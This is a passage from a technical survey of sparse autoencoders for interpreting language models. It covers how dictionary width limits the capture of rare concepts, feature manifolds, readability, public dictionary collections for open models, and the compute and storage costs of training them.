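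The tests also covered chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Common elements almost always had a latent, while rare ones usually did not. Across all four categories and all three dictionaries, whether a concept had a latent depended on how its frequency compared with the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, a concept had about an even chance of having its own latent if its name made up slightly less than one in 12 million tokens.

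If this relationship continues, capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live latents, more than 80 times as many as the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had. If a concept must also appear in the training text a fixed number of times to be learned, the amount of text grows in proportion to the dictionary's width, and the computation grows with the square of the width. Ten times as many latents would then require 100 times as much computation, a steeper increase than in OpenAI's trend.

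Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They estimated that finding them all in every layer would take much more computation than training the model. They called this untenable and said the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

A sparse autoencoder can preserve information about a concept without having a latent for it. If one latent represents large cities that are not capitals and another represents places in New York State, the two together identify New York City. The model can still use the reconstruction to talk about the city, but someone who searches the labels for it will not find it. An auditor looking for something rare, such as knowledge of a particular pathogen, could miss it for the same reason.

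An auditor who knows the subject in advance can make a dictionary more likely to learn features for it by training the dictionary on more text about that subject. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this specialised sampling improves access to rare concepts. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were trained on text similar to the model's own training data, so their results can't separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the model's data from the effect of its frequency in the dictionary's. Either way, specialised sampling requires knowing what to look for, so it can't help when nobody knows, which is when dictionaries are most valuable.

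Some of the latents added in wider dictionaries represent new concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet's two wider dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart nearby in the narrowest. Others split existing concepts more finely. For example, a single latent for San Francisco in the narrowest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the widest. This is roughly what the theory of atomic features predicts.

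### Curved features that could absorb latents

It is also possible that most of the added latents represent nothing new. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains how this could happen when a feature forms a curve or surface, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. A dictionary can reconstruct a circle with four latents. With 24, each latent can cover a short arc, which slightly lowers the loss because fewer have to be active at each point, but reveals nothing more about the circle.

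The analysis treats training as a way of dividing a fixed number of latents, N, among the features:

total loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Here pᵢ is how often feature *i* is present, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when it is present. An ordinary feature needs one latent, and a second does not reduce the loss further. If all features are like this, the dictionary covers them in order of frequency, and N latents represent N features.

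Suppose a curved feature occurs on one token in ten, has a loss of n^(−0.05) with n latents, and already has 1,000 latents. Adding one more would lower the average loss by about 3.5 millionths, while a latent for an undiscovered feature that occurs on one token in a million would lower it by at most 1 millionth. Training should therefore keep adding latents to the curved feature until it has about 3,300, and only then learn the new feature.

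Michaud and colleagues also worked out what happens if every feature is curved in this way. Let the frequency of the *i*th most common feature fall as i^(−(1+α)), and let the loss on each feature fall as n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found keeps pace with the width. If β is smaller, it grows only as

features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. One curved feature can be enough to cause this shortfall. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

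Nobody knows the real values of α and β. The frequencies of latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but absorption and splitting distort those frequencies. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 by training dictionaries on points from the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions. With these values, real dictionaries would fall in the bad case.

But the spheres were hollow, so every point was the same distance from the centre. Features in real models vary in strength, as Engels and colleagues saw in the circles they studied. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. Training would therefore not favour using extra latents to represent the curve.

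They also looked for crowding in real dictionaries. Latents that share a small curve should point in nearly the same direction. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined closely, each of those neighbours was dead. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or letters, so training may have begun to divide up a curve and then stopped. Dictionaries for the image network InceptionV1 had many more close neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

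The Claude 3 Sonnet results are also some evidence against the bad case. If curved features had absorbed most of the added latents, the frequency at which a concept gets its own latent should have fallen more slowly than the number of live latents rose. Instead, it fell about as fast as that number rose across all three dictionaries. However, the test covered only concepts with one-word names, and the simulation suggests that the problem could appear suddenly at greater widths.

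### Whether wider dictionaries stay readable

Larger models can produce more sophisticated latents. One in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and other faults in code. When Templeton and colleagues forced the latent to be active on code that had no error, Claude produced an error message anyway. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. Another latent responded to functions that perform addition, including those that do so only by calling another function.

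Latents in the same dictionaries also responded to images of the things they represented, although the researchers had trained the dictionaries only on text. The researchers chose these cases because they were interesting, so they show what is possible in a large model but not how common it is.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) measured readability across a whole collection of dictionaries. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to pick out the passages that activated the latent from a shuffled list. In dictionaries for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, greater width improved reconstruction but did not significantly affect readability. Rarer latents were slightly easier to describe than common ones.

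O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on embeddings of scientific abstracts. A language model predicted latents' activations from their labels less accurately when the dictionaries were wider and had more active latents. The three main dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, with 16, 32 and 64 active respectively, so comparing them can't separate the effect of width from that of sparsity. The researchers suggest that smaller dictionaries learn coarser features, which are easier to identify.

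*FADE* also reported worse fits in wider dictionaries. Part of the disagreement may come from the tests, because random text rarely exposes an overly broad description. Testing whether the descriptions in Gemma Scope 2 are as precise as the latents would require hard negatives. The tests on the 1-billion-parameter model also don't show what happens in the 27-billion-parameter one.

### Dictionaries for open models

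Outside researchers cannot see the activations of most commercial models, and few can afford to train hundreds of dictionaries, so much of their work depends on public collections of dictionaries for open models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released the first large collection to cover all the layers of models with several billion weights, and said that high training costs had limited research outside industry. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 dictionaries for a single model two months later.

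| Collection | Language models | Layers and places | Widths | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights, and part of the 27-billion version | Every layer of the two smaller models, including attention and MLP outputs | 16,000 to at least 262,000 | Google's own |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer, including attention and MLP outputs | 32,000 and 131,000 | SlimPajama, a public collection |
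| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion weights | Every layer, including attention and MLP outputs | 16,000 and 262,000, with up to 1 million at four layers | Google's own, plus conversations |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen models from 1.7 to 35 billion weights | Residual stream at every layer | 32,000 to 131,000 | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Chat versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights | Every layer of the two smaller models, but only the first nine of the largest | 16,000 and 65,000 | FineWeb-Edu, a public collection |

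The 2026 collections cover somewhat larger models than Gemma Scope did, but their dictionaries are no wider. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, which introduced Qwen3-Instruct SAE in June 2026, reaches millions by adding up many modestly sized dictionaries. The smallest model has 28 layers, each with three dictionaries of 65,536 latents, for a total of about 5.5 million. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary had six times that total at a single point in the model.

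The researchers built that collection with 14 graphics processors and between 5 and 9 billion tokens per model, so a moderately equipped group can do this kind of work. But dictionaries for attention outputs preserved the model's predictions less well than those for the residual stream and MLP outputs, and increasing their width from 16,000 to 65,000 made the results less stable across layers. The wider dictionaries may have divided stable features into less consistent pieces. The researchers did not test broadly how readable the latents were.

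*Qwen-Scope* describes a model that slipped into Chinese while answering in English. Ranking the latents by activation revealed a strongly active one for Chinese text, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. Simpler tools can also address known problems of this kind, so the case is weak evidence about whether the dictionaries cover what a model with 27 or 35 billion weights represents.

Training still seems possible on even larger models. In 2025 Goodfire trained dictionaries on DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion weights, and Anthropic has used dictionaries to audit Claude Opus 4.6. However, a dictionary trained on a very large model may cover only the model's common features.

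Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope 2 after deprioritizing fundamental work on dictionaries. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team still hoped the community would find it useful. The team adopted some recent improvements, such as Matryoshka training, and eliminated latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

### What a full set costs

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token. Suppose researchers want one dictionary of 131,072 latents for the residual stream at every layer. Each latent has 4,096 weights in the encoder and another 4,096 in the decoder:

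4,096 × 131,072 × 2 ≈ 1.07 billion weights per layer

The autoencoders for all 32 layers have about 34 billion weights in total, over four times as many as the language model. The table lists the other resource requirements, assuming two bytes per number and 10 billion tokens of training text.

| Cost | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.07 billion | 34 billion |
| Storage for the finished dictionary | 2.1 gigabytes | 69 gigabytes |
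| Encoder multiplications per token | 0.54 billion | 17 billion |
| Storage for the training activations | 82 terabytes | 2.6 petabytes |
| Latents to label | 131,072 | 4.2 million |

Running a dictionary at one layer adds about 7% to the model's own computation, which is reasonable for monitoring. Running one at each of the 32 layers takes about twice as much computation as the model.

Training a sparse autoencoder takes less computation than its number of weights suggests. If the autoencoder and the language model need about the same computation per weight and token, training 34 billion dictionary weights on 10 billion tokens takes as much computation as training the 8-billion-weight model on 43 billion tokens. This is less than 0.5% of the training compute for a model of that size trained on 10 trillion tokens.

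Public collections of dictionaries take much more computing and storage because researchers want several widths, sparsity levels and places in each layer. He et al. trained dictionaries of two widths for four targets in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. By the same arithmetic, the full set has about 172 billion weights, more than 20 times as many as the model. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute as it took to train Gemma 2 9B and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion weights. A large AI company can afford work on this scale, but few universities can.

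These collections still fall far short of the billion latents needed to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, a dictionary that wide at every layer would have about 262 trillion weights. If each concept had to appear 1,000 times, training the dictionaries would take a trillion tokens and about 3,300 times as much computation as training the model on 10 trillion tokens. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed number of appearances, but even ten would require 33 times the model's training computation, which is more than any developer would use to inspect a model.

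The resources needed for a language model's dictionaries depend on the size of its residual stream and its number of layers, so its total number of weights is a poor guide. The largest model in Qwen-Scope has 35 billion weights, but its residual stream holds only 2,048 numbers, because most of the weights are in its experts. Dictionaries of 131,072 latents for each of its 40 layers have about 21 billion weights in total, fewer than the model. This comparison doesn't show whether 131,072 latents per layer are enough for a model of this size.

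Tracing circuits with a cross-layer transcoder takes even more weights, because each latent can also write to later layers. A model with 32 layers needs 528 sets of output directions instead of 32. At 131,072 latents per layer, the transcoder would have about 300 billion weights for a model with 8 billion. McDougall and colleagues trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights. For larger models, they trained dictionaries that span four selected layers.

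The rival methods avoid much of this computation. A probe for one property needs only a single direction. Reading neurons requires no additional training, and Cammarata reports that they are mostly readable even in models with trillions of weights.

### Cheaper designs

Researchers have tried to reduce the compute sparse autoencoders need by sharing work between layers, running only part of the dictionary, or building many latents from fewer directions.

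*Group-SAE* (2024) trains one dictionary for each group of neighbouring layers, which contain much of the same information because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Dividing 32 layers into eight groups would reduce the 34 billion weights in the example to about 8.6 billion. However, the model may represent a feature along slightly different directions at different layers, in which case a shared dictionary either needs several latents for that feature or represents it less accurately.

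Templeton and colleagues suggested reducing the encoder's work with a mixture of experts, which divides the latents into groups and uses a small router to choose one group for each token. With 131,072 latents in 32 groups, the encoder calculates only 4,096 activations per token, which reduces its work nearly 32-fold. The dictionary still takes as much storage. Some latents may also be redundant, because a common feature that appears in tokens sent to different groups needs a copy in each.

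A factorised encoder builds latents by combining readings from shorter lists. For example, two lists of 16 readings give 256 pairs, each of which can become a latent. The encoder then needs 32 directions instead of 256, although the decoder stays the same size. This suits features that are combinations, such as a colour and a shape. For unrelated features, the pairs impose a pattern that the model may not have.

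All three reductions are calculated for ideal cases, and a design that saves computation can still lose features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe routing, layer transfer and shared dictionaries, and write that researchers have yet to establish what structure these methods preserve from one part of the model to another. Similar doubts apply to the 73-fold saving in the Expander dictionaries' decoders.

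McDougall and colleagues give a more practical account of saving computation in a large project. Computation in a cross-layer transcoder would normally grow with the square of the number of layers, but they made it grow roughly linearly by skipping latents that were zero. The number of weights still grew with the square, so they had to split them across many chips.

They also saved training time by building multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones. Simply joining the single-layer ones produced many latents for the same concept at different layers, so they worked through the layers in order and, each time they selected a latent, ruled out its closest matches in later layers. After training, the latents' directions were still fairly similar to their initial directions, which suggests that the single-layer dictionaries had already learned much of what the multi-layer ones needed. For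 chat models, they fine-tuned the original models' dictionaries on conversations instead of training new ones from scratch.

These savings make it easier to produce collections of the current size, but they don't reduce the number of latents that rare concepts require. Even if routing cut the total computation for the billion-latent project by a factor of 32, the project would still take about 100 times as much computation as training the model.
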